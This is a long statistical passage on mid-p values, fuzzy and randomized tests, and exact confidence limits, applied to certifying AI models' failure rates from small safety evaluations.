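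This is a good reason to prefer the mid-p value as a graded measure of evidence. It matters less for certification, because the squared-error penalty does not limit the rate of false certificates. An evaluator who has promised that at most 5% of models at the threshold will pass therefore cannot rely on this theory to keep that promise.

### How far the real error rate strays

Agresti and Gottard plotted the sizes of the mid-p and exact tests for a single rate, with a null hypothesis that the rate is at most one half. The mid-p test's size fluctuated around 5%. Direct calculation gives it a size of 5.5% with 10 items, 5.8% with 20, 4.4% with 100 and 5.2% with 200. The exact test's size is only 1.1% with 10 items.

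The size differs from the level by at most half the probability of the boundary outcome, because rounding changes φ by at most one half. That probability shrinks as items are added, so the size can exceed the level by a large amount only in small samples.

The mid-p value does not always remove the conservatism, even when it is large. In their ten-trial example, Armitage and Berry find a mid-p value of 0.0655 for two successes, which is above 0.05, so the test's size is still 2.2%. They warn against interpreting a mid-p value as the probability of getting a significant result by chance.

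Most of the evidence favouring the mid-p value comes from comparisons of two groups. For example, two models might each be tested on a separate set of items, with their passes and failures recorded in a 2×2 table. The null hypothesis is that both models have the same failure rate, which is unknown. Fisher's exact test avoids needing this rate by treating the total number of failures as fixed and calculating how likely each split between the models would be if the null hypothesis were true.

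Phipps (2003), in *Inequalities Between Hypergeometric Tails*, gives a medical example in which a certain kind of appendix pain occurred in 5 of 15 patients in one group and 1 of 16 in the other. If the 6 cases fall at random among the 31 patients, the probability that the first group has 5 or more is 0.072. The mid-p value is 0.039, so here too the result is significant at the 5% level only with the mid-p value.

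The largest check is by Hirji, Tan and Elashoff in 1991. They calculated the false-rejection rate of the mid-p version of Fisher's test for 3,125 combinations of sample sizes and a success rate common to both groups. According to Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, the rate was at or below 5% in typically 90 to 95% of these combinations. Phipps describes the excess in the rest as mild. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina (2007) compared five tests in *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials* and found that the mid-p version keeps to the stated level for certain sample sizes and has more power than Fisher's test. They consider Fisher's test so conservative that analysts should look for alternatives.

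This record does not apply to the running example. In a 2×2 table, the total number of failures varies from one study to the next, and each total has its own set of possible p-values. The mid-p test rejects too often for some totals and too rarely for others. When there are very few failures in total, it cannot reject however they are split between the groups. The overall error rate is an average over these totals, so the excesses and shortfalls partly cancel. A single count tested against a fixed threshold has only one set of possible p-values, so no such averaging occurs. For the 20% threshold, the mid-p test's error rate exceeds 5% at nine of the 20 item counts from 11 to 30.

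### A Bayesian reading of the same number

The mid-p value also gives an approximate answer to a different question, which a certifier may want to ask: how probable is it, given the score, that the model's failure rate is 20% or more? An exact p-value does not answer this, because it is a probability of scores, not of failure rates. A Bayesian analysis does, but it needs a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each failure rate was before the evaluation.

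Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior for this purpose when they have no particular information. For a failure rate, it is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a pass to the data. According to Agresti and Gottard, R. D. Routledge showed in 1994 that the resulting posterior probability of the null hypothesis approximately equals the one-sided mid-p value when the threshold is one half.

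A standard identity relating the binomial and beta distributions explains why. The exact p-value of 0.069 equals the posterior probability that the failure rate is at least 20% under a prior equivalent to one extra failure. The probability of more extreme results, 0.0115, equals the posterior probability of the same event under a prior equivalent to one extra pass. The mid-p value is the average of these two probabilities, and the Jeffreys prior is midway between the two priors.

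At a threshold of 20%, averaging two probabilities gives a noticeably different result from averaging two priors. For 1 failure in 20, the mid-p value is 0.040, while the Jeffreys posterior probability is 0.032.

Under a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible and acts like one extra failure and one extra pass, the posterior probability is 0.058. Phipps proves an identity that connects this figure to the mid-p value. Adding one trial to a binomial count turns the tail probability into a weighted average of two neighbouring tails, with weights that depend on the threshold. In the running example, the average is 0.8 × 0.069 + 0.2 × 0.0115, or about 0.058. At a threshold of one half, the weights are equal and the posterior probability is exactly the mid-p value.

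So 0.040 is a reasonable rough posterior probability for a certifier who began with no strong opinion. It would be too low for one with good reason to expect trouble, for example because most earlier models of the same family had failed more than 20% of such items. The posterior probability also differs from the share of models at the threshold that pass, which is 6.9% in the running example.

### Gains in power and where they come from

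In 1989 Barnard published a paper called *On alleged gains in power from lower p-values*. The running example shows why a statistician might call such gains "alleged". Any sensible test on the number of failures certifies up to some maximum count. The mid-p test at the 5% level and the exact test at the 7% level both certify up to 1 failure, so they are the same test, with the same power and the same false-certification rate. The mid-p test gains power over the exact test at the 5% level by raising the cut-off, not by using more information from the data, and this pushes the false-certification rate above the stated 5%.

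Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues count Barnard among the early advocates of the mid-p value. As Armitage and Berry explain, he recommended reporting it alongside the exact p-value, using the exact value to measure significance when the data are judged alone and the mid-p value to measure the strength of evidence that will be combined with other studies. Armitage and Berry also recommend reporting both, but they put more weight on the mid-p value because readers rarely use a study without support from others. A certificate that depends on a single evaluation is one of the exceptions, so it should use the exact value under Barnard's distinction.

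Fay and Hunsberger, medical statisticians at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, call a test valid if its false-rejection rate never exceeds the level, whatever the true rates are under the null hypothesis. They describe mid-p methods as "improving accuracy by sacrificing validity" and recommend them for comparing two groups only if validity "is not vital". Fay repeats the warning in *Mid-p Adjustment for exact2x2* (2026), the notes to a software package. In an example there, comparing 6 successes in 12 with 15 in 17 gives a two-sided exact p-value of 0.065 and a mid-p value of 0.036. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues observe that analysts often prefer the ordinary p-value in settings such as clinical trials, where the false-rejection rate must not exceed the stated level.

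Fay and Hunsberger also describe a way to use mid-p values and keep the guarantee when comparing two groups. The analyst computes the mid-p value of every possible pair of scores, but uses these values only to rank the pairs from most to least extreme. The reported p-value is the probability of a pair ranked at least as extreme as the observed one, maximized over all success rates the two groups could share. With 20 observations per group, true success rates of 40% and 80%, and a one-sided level of 2.5%, this test has a power of 73%. The method doesn't help with a single count of failures, because fewer failures are always stronger evidence of safety, so the ranking is already fixed.

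### Right on average, over which studies?

Defenders of the mid-p value reply that a worst-case guarantee is the wrong target. StatsDirect's help page *Mid P* explains that exact methods align the stated level with the maximum error rate, while mid-p methods align it with the mean error rate. Agresti and Gottard consider the mid-p approach excellent for someone who applies a method across many studies with different true rates and wants the overall error rate to be close to the stated one. That person has to accept an error rate above the stated one in some of the studies. Agresti, who dismissed randomization as unacceptable in practice, also calls adjustments such as the mid-p value sensible for highly discrete data.

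The certification results partly support this reply. If a model's true failure rate is exactly 20%, its chance of being certified, averaged over all item counts from 11 to 30, is 4.8% with the mid-p test and 2.2% with the exact test. An agency that ran many evaluations of varying length would come close to its stated 5% error rate with the mid-p test, and would certify more good models than with the exact test.

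But the average depends on the mix of studies. An agency that always uses 20 items has a false-certification rate of 6.9% for threshold models, and running more evaluations does not lower it. A developer who can choose the number of items can also manipulate the mix by picking 11, 19 or 27, where the mid-p test certifies threshold models 7 to 9% of the time. Under the exact test, the developer can still choose a favourable number of items, but the rate never exceeds 5%. A regulator who wants the mid-p test's power should therefore fix the number of items and publish the test's actual size, which is easy to calculate for a known threshold.

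Excess errors also do less harm in some tests than in others. In the running example, they are certificates issued to unsafe models. When the null hypothesis is "not dangerous", they are false alarms, and the extra power helps detect dangerous models. With 19 hazardous tasks instead of 20, for instance, the mid-p test raises the alarm at 7 solved tasks (mid-p value 0.045), whereas the exact test requires 8. Using the mid-p test increases the false-alarm rate at a true solve rate of 20% from 2.3% to 6.8%, and the chance of catching a model that can solve 35% of such tasks from 33% to 52%. Evaluators whose alarm only triggers further testing may well accept that tradeoff, even if they would insist on the exact test before issuing a certificate.

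## Can the boundary outcome be reported without drawing the random number?

After 1 failure in 20, the randomized test uses a random draw to decide whether to certify the model, while using the mid-p value certifies it but gives a false-certification rate above 5%. Geyer and Meeden (2005), in *Fuzzy and Randomized Confidence Intervals and P-Values*, proposed reporting the randomized test's rejection probability φ instead of making the draw. For 1 failure in 20, φ is 0.67. Every analyst who runs the same test gets that number, and a developer cannot repeat the draw in the hope of passing.

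### One function, three results

Geyer and Meeden write φ as a function of three quantities: the score x, the level α and the hypothesized value θ, which here is the failure-rate threshold. When low scores are the extreme ones,

- φ(x, α, θ) = 1 if P(X ≤ x) ≤ α
- φ(x, α, θ) = 0 if P(X < x) ≥ α
- φ(x, α, θ) = (α − P(X < x)) / P(X = x) otherwise

with all probabilities computed at a true failure rate of θ. Fixing two of the three quantities and varying the other gives three kinds of result. Geyer and Meeden call them fuzzy, after the theory of fuzzy sets, in which an object can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1.

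With the level at 5% and the threshold at 20%, the fuzzy decision φ is 1 for no failures, 0.67 for 1 failure and 0 for 2 or more.

With the score at 1 failure and the threshold at 20%, φ is 0 for levels up to 0.012, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.069. At a level of 0.025, it is 0.23. As a function of the level, φ is the cumulative distribution of a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.012 and 0.069, the range of values the randomized p-value could take. This whole range is the fuzzy p-value.

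When the score is 1 failure and the level is 5%, 1 − φ is the degree to which each possible failure rate belongs to a fuzzy confidence interval. Rates up to 13.9% belong fully, and rates of 21.6% or more don't belong at all. Between those rates, the degree falls as the rate rises, and is 0.92 at 15%, 0.62 at 18% and 0.33 at 20%.

All three results are exact, as the randomized test is, but only on average. If a model's true failure rate is exactly 20%, φ averages 5% over repeated evaluations, and the true rate's degree of membership in the fuzzy interval averages 95%. A fuzzy decision of 0.67 neither grants nor refuses a certificate, so the rate of false certificates depends on how people act on it. If they count every φ of one half or more as a pass, they are running the mid-p test, which has a size of 6.9%.

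### What other statisticians made of it

In *Comment*, which the journal printed with the proposal, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2005) found little new in the mathematics of the intervals, because statisticians had been studying randomized intervals without drawing the random number since at least 1973. They liked the graph of an interval with sloping edges because the analyst doesn't have to announce a 30% probability of having 95% confidence in some value. They thought the definition of the fuzzy p-value was new and clever, but expected many users to dislike a p-value that is a distribution instead of a number.

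They objected mainly to the goal of exactness. Most statistical models are only approximately correct, so a stated 95% can only mean "about 95%", and they see "no point" in randomized procedures once an analyst accepts this, whether or not the random number is drawn. They also found that, for 5 to 20 trials, the fuzzy interval is longer on average than the modified Wilson interval, a good ordinary interval whose coverage averages 95.9% with 10 trials. The fuzzy interval is also longer than the best randomized interval, which John Pratt derived in 1961, by 0.065 with 5 trials and 0.025 with 10.

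The comparison of lengths matters little for certification because it concerns two-sided intervals. A certifier tests in one direction, where the test behind φ is the most powerful at every failure rate below the threshold. The argument about approximate models is more serious. Brown and colleagues concede that the binomial model sometimes holds very precisely, but a set of 20 related prompts is a doubtful case, because a model that fails one prompt may well fail similar ones. An evaluator who isn't sure of the binomial probabilities should not attach meaning to the second decimal of φ. Even so, the evaluator has to decide how to treat 1 failure, and the two fixed rules have sizes of 1.2% and 6.9%, which are not close to 5% in the way that 95.9% is close to 95%.

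Agresti and Gottard developed a simpler version of fuzzy inference but advised against it for general use because they thought most scientists would find it unsuitable. They recommended the mid-p value, the midpoint of the fuzzy p-value's range. Roger Berger and George Casella also doubted that the fuzzy inference proposal would be useful in practice.

Gelman (2005), in *Comment*, suggested a compromise: report a good approximate interval as the main result and add the fuzzy one to show the range of possibilities. He also compared fuzzy p-values with Bayesian ones, which average over a distribution of p-values to give a single number but require a prior. The fuzzy method displays the distribution without averaging it.

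The most favorable response came from genetics. In *Comment*, Thompson (2005) works with quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the path by which a stretch of DNA descended through a family. Her fuzzy p-value is the distribution of p-values over the possible states of the unobserved quantity, given the data. It separates how much the data reveal about the DNA's descent from how strongly that descent counts against the null hypothesis. Disputed grades pose a similar problem in safety evaluations. Suppose 19 responses are clear passes and graders cannot agree on the twentieth. The exact p-value is 0.012 if the twentieth passes and 0.069 if it fails, and an evaluator could report both, each with its probability. But Thompson's guarantee holds only if those probabilities are correct under the null hypothesis, and a grader's hunch that a response is "probably fine" does not meet that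 condition.

### Later work and software

Few analysts adopted the method. Felix, Garcia and Sousa (2026), in *FRCI*, blame a lack of ready-made software and provide an R package that computes and plots fuzzy intervals. That can't be the whole explanation, since Geyer and Meeden had published their own package, and calculating φ for a single count requires only a few binomial probabilities.

The same team had already proposed a new kind of fuzzy interval in *A Fuzzy Approach for Randomized Confidence Intervals* (Felix, Garcia and Sousa, 2025). The analyst chooses a reference value, which is a parameter value of special interest, and builds the interval that is shortest on average when that value is true. The team compares this to filling a knapsack with the objects that have the most value per unit of weight and cutting the last one to fit. In the running example, φ is the fraction of "1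 failure" that fits.

An evaluator who expects good models to fail about 5% of items could take 5% as the reference value. For rates above the reference value, the new interval uses the same one-sided tests as certification, so after 1 failure the 20% threshold again has a membership of 0.33. The interval's lower end is less useful. If a model failed 10 of 20 items, a true rate just above 5% still has full membership, because these one-sided tests reject only when the failure count is low. The method therefore suits claims that a rate is below some limit, and its intervals can be wide when the true rate is far from the reference value.

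### Reporting φ only when it matters

For most scores φ is 0 or 1 and adds nothing to the verdict. *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (Habiger, 2014) therefore recommends computing φ first. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis if φ is 1, retains it if φ is 0, and in either case stops there. Otherwise the analyst reports φ and the fuzzy p-value, but still reaches a verdict by drawing U or by fixing it at one half (the mid-p value) or 1 (the exact p-value).

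The reader can then see in which direction the chosen method errs. Habiger's examples test whether a success rate exceeds one half. Eight successes in 10 trials give a mid-p value of 0.033 and a φ of 0.89. The mid-p test rejects, and because φ is above one half, the analyst can add that the test rejects a true null hypothesis slightly too often (its size is 5.5%). Eight successes in 11 trials give a mid-p value of 0.073 and a φ of 0.21. Here the test does not reject, and the analyst can add that it rejects a true null hypothesis too rarely (its size is 3.3%).

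Habiger points out that the verdict usually doesn't depend on the random number, in the ten-trial example 96% of the time. That figure assumes that the null hypothesis is true. The boundary outcome is common among models that should be certified, though rare among those that should be refused. In the running example, a model at the 20% threshold has exactly 1 failure in only 6% of evaluations, compared with 38% for a model with a true failure rate of 5% and 27% for one with a rate of 2%.

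It also has large effects when an analyst runs many tests. Habiger reanalysed a study that compared the activity of 12,488 genes in two kinds of fat cell. The verdict was automatic for all but 153 genes, which each had a φ of 0.94. Habiger rejected the null hypothesis for none of these 153 using exact p-values, all of them using mid-p values, and 140 using one set of random draws. A reader who saw only one of these sets of results would not know that 153 findings depended on a convention.

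### A specimen safety report

Applied to a safety evaluation, the proposal could take the following form. It is an application of the theory and not an existing practice among AI evaluators. Before the evaluation, the evaluator publishes the number of items, the threshold, the level and the rule for dealing with a boundary outcome. Afterwards the report gives one line:

*1 failure in 20 items. Claim tested: failure rate below 20%, at the 5% level. Exact p-value 0.069; mid-p value 0.040; φ = 0.67. Verdict: boundary.*

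The lines for the neighbouring scores would contain these figures:

| Failures in 20 | Exact p-value | Mid-p value | φ at the 5% level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 1 | Certified |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.040 | 0.67 | Boundary |
| 2 | 0.206 | 0.138 | 0 | Not certified |

Anyone with the count can recompute the other columns, so φ adds no evidence. But it shows where 5% lies between the sizes of the two fixed rules, which few readers would calculate themselves. Refusing the certificate after 1 failure gives a size of 1.2% and granting it gives 6.9%, so 5% lies 67% of the way from the lower figure to the higher.

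Two evaluations can both end in a boundary verdict but have very different values of φ. One failure in 14 items has a φ of 0.04, and certifying at that score would give the test a size of 19.8%. Two failures in 29 items have a φ of 0.95, and certifying there would raise the size only to 5.2%. An ordinary report would describe both results as "not significant at the 5% level".

Some tools for testing AI agents already return more than two verdicts. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a framework that returns Pass if the confidence interval for an agent's pass rate lies entirely at or above a threshold, Fail if it lies entirely below, and Inconclusive otherwise. At a threshold of 85%, an agent whose interval starts at 78.9% after 50 trials is Inconclusive. A 90% pass rate over 200 trials gives an interval from 85.3% to 93.5%, so the verdict is Pass. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes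 an audit protocol for AI research agents that uses the verdicts Pass, Refuted, Inconclusive and Not evaluated. The protocol gives a reason for each inconclusive result, either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty.

"Inconclusive" in this sense is much broader than "boundary". With 20 items and a 20% threshold, AgentAssay's rule would return Inconclusive for any count from 1 to 7 failures, because those counts don't establish whether the failure rate is below or above 20%. The boundary verdict applies only to the single score at which neither always passing nor always failing gives a test size of exactly 5%. A safety report could use both terms, but either way it should make clear that "not certified" after 2 failures does not mean "shown to be unsafe".

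### Why 0.67 is not the probability that the model is safe

φ is calculated only from the level and the probabilities of scores at a 20% failure rate, so "φ = 0.67" next to a safety verdict does not mean there is a 67% chance that the model is safe. Calculating that chance would also require knowing how common safe models are, which the formula does not include. Readers will be tempted to make this mistake, and the language of fuzzy sets encourages it. Felix and colleagues, introducing their R package, explain a degree of membership as "how much we believe" that something belongs to a set.

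φ changes with the level the evaluator chooses, which cannot affect whether the model is safe. For the same model and the same 1 failure, φ is 0.23 at a level of 2.5%, 0.67 at 5% and 1 at 7%.

In a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, the probability that the true failure rate is below 20% is 99% after no failures, 94% after 1 and 82% after 2, whereas φ is 1, 0.67 and 0. Reading φ as the probability that the model is safe would therefore understate that probability after 1 failure, and by far more after 2. Under a prior that favors high failure rates, φ could overstate it instead. After no failures, φ is 1 whatever the prior, even though 20 passes never make it certain that a model is safe.

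A report can reduce the risk by stating what the number means: "A randomized test at the 5% level would certify a model with this score 67% of the time." This wording is clumsy, but it describes the test procedure without making a claim about the model.

### From 0.67 to a release decision

A developer or regulator eventually has to release a model or hold it back, and a result such as 67% doesn't settle which. An evaluator who reports φ leaves the hard step to this decision-maker, which is a fair reason to doubt the method's practical value. The decision-maker has several options.

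**Treating the boundary as a failure** gives the exact test again, but labeling the boundary outcome separately still has some use. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out rules for agents that propose changes to themselves. Under these rules, the current version stays in place whether a change is rejected or inconclusive, but the logs record which it was because the difference matters for developing later candidates. When the null hypothesis is "not dangerous", the cautious default is instead to raise the alarm at the boundary. In the capability evaluation, the boundary outcome is 7 solved tasks out of 20, with a φ of 0.33. Raising the alarm there increases the chance of catching a model that can solve 35% of such tasks from 40% to 58%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate at a true solve rate of 20% from 3.2% to 8.7%.

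After a boundary outcome, an analyst can collect more items and run a follow-up test on them, with φ as its significance level. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) proves that this preserves the overall significance level. In effect, the new items replace the random number. If the follow-up certifies a threshold model at most 67% of the time, the overall size is at most 5%. The paper describes a randomized test as a special case of this procedure in which the follow-up data are uninformative.

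A level of 67% is very lenient, so the follow-up needs only 2 new items. A model at the threshold passes both with probability 64%, which is below the 67% limit. The evaluator can therefore certify after 1 failure in 20 if the model passes both new items.

| After 1 failure in 20 | Overall size | Power at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the certificate | 1.2% | 36% |
| Draw U | 5.0% | 61% |
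| Run 2 new items, allow no failures | 4.8% | 70% |
| Run 6 new items, allow 1 failure | 4.9% | 72% |
| Run 20 new items, allow 4 failures | 4.8% | 73% |

Two new items give more power than the random draw, because a good model passes both 90% of the time. They also match the power of a test planned with 22 items from the start, and the evaluator needs them only after exactly 1 failure. Longer follow-ups add little power and can produce strange-looking results. Under the last rule, a model with 5 failures in 40 items gets a certificate, although an exact test planned with 40 items would allow only 3. The rule is valid because few threshold models reach the follow-up, but a regulator might find that hard to explain publicly.

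The evaluator must fix the number of new items before running them. Suppose a developer plans 2 new items, sees the model fail one, and then extends the follow-up to 6 with 1 failure allowed. A threshold model now passes the follow-up 77% of the time, and the overall size rises to 5.6%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* similarly allows additional sampling only under a plan made in advance or a method designed for repeated looks at the data. Koning and van Meer's result lets the evaluator design the follow-up after seeing the first 20 results, but a published rule is still safer. The new items must also come from the same source as the old ones, because a developer who writes them after a failure has an incentive to make them easy.

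At the boundary outcome, an evaluator can issue a weaker certificate. Koning (2024), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, also wants analysts to report φ without drawing, and proposes treating "reject at level α with probability q" as equivalent to "reject at level α/q". One failure in 20 then leads to a certificate at level 0.05/0.67, or 7.5%, while no failures leads to one at 5%. Suppose each certificate scores 1 divided by its level and each refusal scores 0. For a threshold model, the average score, weighted by the probabilities of 0 and 1 failures, is 20 × 0.0115 + 13.3 × 0.0576, or 1. Instead of the usual guarantee, a valid procedure keeps this average at or below 1 under the null hypothesis, which makes the score an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence with that bound. The scheme suits a regulator who can attach different conditions to different grades of certificate.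 Someone who needs a single yes or no still has to decide whether 7.5% is good enough.

A regulator can decide by weighing the harm of a wrong release against that of a wrong refusal. This requires the probability that the model is unsafe, but not φ. Under the uniform prior, that probability is 5.8% after 1 failure, so releasing the model has the lower expected loss unless a wrong release is more than about 16 times as bad as a wrong refusal (0.942/0.058). The break-even ratio is 107 after no failures and about 4.6 after 2. A regulator who puts the ratio at 10 would release a model with 1 failure but not one with 2, and a regulator who puts it at 50 would release neither. These figures depend on the prior, and the calculation treats a true failure rate of 21% as no worse than one of 60%, which a serious analysis would not do. But with this method the regulator has to state how bad a wrong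 release would be, a judgement that a 5% level leaves unstated.

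## What upper limit on the failure rate can a coarse score support?

An upper confidence limit is the point above which a test rejects every failure rate, given the observed score. Each reader can compare the limit with their own threshold, whereas a verdict on the 20% threshold does not help a customer who needs the failure rate to be below 10% or a regulator who would accept 25%.

### Turning a test into a limit

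To find the limit, the evaluator repeats the test at every possible threshold and keeps the rates that the test does not reject. Statisticians call this inverting the test. For 1 failure in 20, the p-values at some thresholds are:

| Threshold | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.392 | 0.257 |
| 15% | 0.176 | 0.107 |
| 18.9% | 0.085 | 0.050 |
| 20% | 0.069 | 0.040 |
| 21.6% | 0.050 | 0.029 |
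| 25% | 0.024 | 0.014 |

The exact p-value falls to 0.05 at a failure rate of 21.6%, which is therefore the exact 95% upper limit. The mid-p value falls to 0.05 at a lower rate, giving a limit of 18.9%. Either limit is low enough for the regulator who accepts 25% to certify the model, but too high for the customer who needs 10% to rely on it.

Three kinds of limit solve the same equation and differ only in the weight w that they give to the observed score x:

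P(X < x) + w · P(X = x) = 0.05

Here the probabilities are those for a true failure rate of θ, and the limit is the θ that solves the equation. Clopper and Pearson's exact limit, from 1934, sets w to 1. Stevens's randomized limit sets it to the random number U, and the mid-p limit sets it to one half. For 1 failure in 20 the equation becomes

(1 − θ)²⁰ + w · 20θ(1 − θ)¹⁹ = 0.05

Stevens's limit can fall anywhere from 13.9%, when U is 0, to 21.6%, when U is 1.

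Many reports give a two-sided interval instead. A 95% interval of this kind splits the 5% between its ends. The upper end solves the equation above with 0.025 on the right, and the lower end solves

P(X > x) + w · P(X = x) = 0.025

with 1 − U in place of U for Stevens's interval. The upper end is therefore a 97.5% limit, which is higher. Zhu and Chang report such a case from their simulator, where a check on the data turned away 1 of 20 components. The exact two-sided interval runs from 0.1% to 24.9%. An evaluator who only wants to show that a rate is low gains nothing from the lower end and pays for it with a looser upper one.

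The exact two-sided interval can be very wide in very small samples. Agresti and Gottard point out that with 5 items, the 95% interval includes 50% whatever the score. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 5 passes in 5 is 45%. For readers who need both a lower and an upper limit, Agresti and Min recommend inverting a single two-sided test instead of two one-sided ones. With 10 items and no failures, one such method, by Blyth and Still, lowers the upper limit from 30.8% to 26.7% and still guarantees 95% coverage. The one-sided exact limit is 25.9%.

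In an evaluation for a dangerous capability, the lower confidence limit is the useful one. For the model that solved 7 of 20 hazardous tasks, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its solve rate is 17.7% by the exact method and 19.3% by the mid-p method. Both limits are below 20%, so neither method triggers the alarm.

### How often the limits miss

An upper limit misses when it falls below the true failure rate, and its coverage is the share of evaluations in which it does not miss. If a model's true rate is exactly 20%, the limit misses whenever the test at the 20% threshold rejects, so the miss rate equals the size of that test. The miss rate is 1.2% for the exact limit and 6.9% for the mid-p limit.

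But the miss rate depends on the true rate, which the evaluator does not know. With 20 items, the exact limit is always at least 13.9%, so it cannot miss when the true rate is lower. Just above 13.9%, it misses 5% of the time. Its miss rate then falls to 0.8% as the true rate rises to 21.6%, where it jumps back to 5%. The mid-p limit never misses when the true rate is 10.9% or lower. Just above that, it misses 10% of the time, which is twice the stated rate and the most that a mid-p test can reach. Its miss rate falls to 1.5% as the true rate rises to 18.9%, then jumps to 8.5%.

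*Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) proves that, among an important class of methods, the mid-p method gives one-sided limits whose coverage is as close as possible to the stated level at every true rate. The running example shows why. At a true rate of 20%, a limit that rises with the number of failures either never misses or misses whenever the number of failures is at or below some cutoff. The possible miss rates are therefore 0% if it never misses, 1.2% for a cutoff of 0, 6.9% for a cutoff of 1, 20.6% for a cutoff of 2, and so on. The mid-p method gives 6.9%, the rate nearest to 5%.

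But "nearest" treats an excess and a shortfall in coverage of the same size as equally bad, although the shortfall is worse for someone who issues safety certificates. The same work notes that mid-p intervals fail the strict definition of a confidence interval, which requires at least the stated coverage at every true rate. Agresti and Gottard's argument that the mid-p value is about right on average also applies to mid-p intervals. If all true rates from 0 to 100% are equally common, the average coverage of the two-sided mid-p interval is slightly above the stated level, while the exact interval's is well above it even in moderately large samples. That average is a poor guide for certification, where most candidates have low failure rates. The one-sided mid-p limit has its lowest coverage when the true failure rate is just above the limit for zero observed failures.

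### No failures at all

A clean sheet is an evaluation in which the model has no failures. No score is more extreme, so only the probability of the clean sheet itself, (1 − θ)ⁿ, is left in the equation:

- Exact limit: (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.
- Mid-p limit: ½(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.10 and θ is roughly 2.3/n.

The 3 and the 2.3 come from the natural logarithms of 0.05 and 0.10. With 20 clean items, the shortcuts give 15% and 11.5%, slightly above the exact limit of 13.9% and the mid-p limit of 10.9%.

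Doctors know the first shortcut as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the classic discussion of it in 1983, titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?". According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), they argued that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. The simplest estimate of a failure rate, failures divided by items, is zero when there are no failures.

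Evaluators can also use the formulas to calculate how many items they need to certify a given rate. The table includes the number needed if 1 failure occurs.

| Claim: failure rate below | Exact, 0 failures | Mid-p, 0 failures | Exact, 1 failure | Mid-p, 1 failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 11 | 22 | 19 |
| 10% | 29 | 22 | 46 | 40 |
| 5% | 59 | 45 | 93 | 81 |
| 1% | 299 | 230 | 473 | 410 |

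*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, includes some of these counts. It gives 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a failure as enough to bound the failure rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%, respectively, provided the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

When a model passes every item, the mid-p method's 95% upper limit equals the exact method's 90% limit, because both are found by solving (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.10. The mid-p method needs almost a quarter fewer items than the exact 95% method to certify a failure rate below 1% (230 instead of 299), but only because it accepts twice the risk of a false certificate. A model that fails 1% of the time passes every item in 5.0% of evaluations with 299 items and in 9.9% of those with 230.

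*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating control policies trained by trial and error, accepts that risk openly. It certifies a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence and calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough. An evaluator who used the mid-p method and stated 95% confidence would also need 45. The two would have the same evidence and the same chance of being wrong, but only the first would have told the reader what that chance is. (After 1 failure in 20 the discrepancy is slightly smaller. The mid-p limit of 18.9% is the exact limit at 91.5% confidence.)

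A 10% risk may still be a sensible choice, because good models can easily fail a test that allows no failures. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a model's true failure rate is 0.25%. It passes all 299 items 47% of the time and all 230 items 56% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing all 299, a model needs a true failure rate of no more than about 1 in 5,800. An evaluator who finds this too strict can plan for 473 items and allow 1 failure, or lower the stated confidence to 90%.

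When a model has no failures, the equation for Stevens's randomized limit becomes U(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05. If U is below 0.05, no failure rate solves it, because the test rejects every rate, including zero. So one in 20 results with no failures would produce no limit at all. Agresti and Gottard describe a similar problem in the two-sided version, where the lower end of the interval is sometimes above zero even though the model never failed. The method's average coverage is exactly 95% only because it allows these absurd results, which is a good reason not to publish a single randomized limit.

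The limit also depends on what the evaluator counts. Zhu and Chang's limit of 13.9% comes from counting 20 components. They also ran the components under three levels of demand, and the tool wrongly flagged none of the 54 combinations of component and demand level, which gives a limit of 5.4%. They based the safety verdict on the 20 components and treated the lower limit as descriptive, because results for the same component under different levels of demand are not independent evidence.

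### Choosing an interval for a small AI evaluation

Evaluators of language models most often use the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval, which has zero width when there are no failures. Bowyer and colleagues tested it in simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random and generated 200 sets of results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Even with 100 items, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also contained the true rate too rarely. On the 20-question tool-use test, in which a model must type out strings using 26 single-letter tools, some normal intervals extended beyond 100%. The paper's title advises against the approximation below "a few hundred" items, though Bowyer and colleagues decline to name an exact cut-off.

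Averaging over all success rates understates the problem for safety work, where failures are rare. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes all 100 items of a test 37% of the time. The normal interval is then a single point at zero, which misses the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval. Wilson's method also uses a normal approximation, but it computes the spread at each hypothesized failure rate instead of at the observed one, so it gives a sensible answer even when a model has no failures. The choice among these methods can determine whether a model is certified. The table gives one-sided 95% upper limits for 20 items. The last column shows how often a model whose true failure rate equals the limit in the second column would pass every item, which is also how often the method would wrongly place such a model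 at or below that rate.

| Method | Limit after 0 failures | Limit after 1 failure | Clean sheets at the 0-failure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 13.0% | 100% |
| Jeffreys prior | 9.0% | 18.0% | 15% |
| Mid-p | 10.9% | 18.9% | 10% |
| Wilson | 11.9% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
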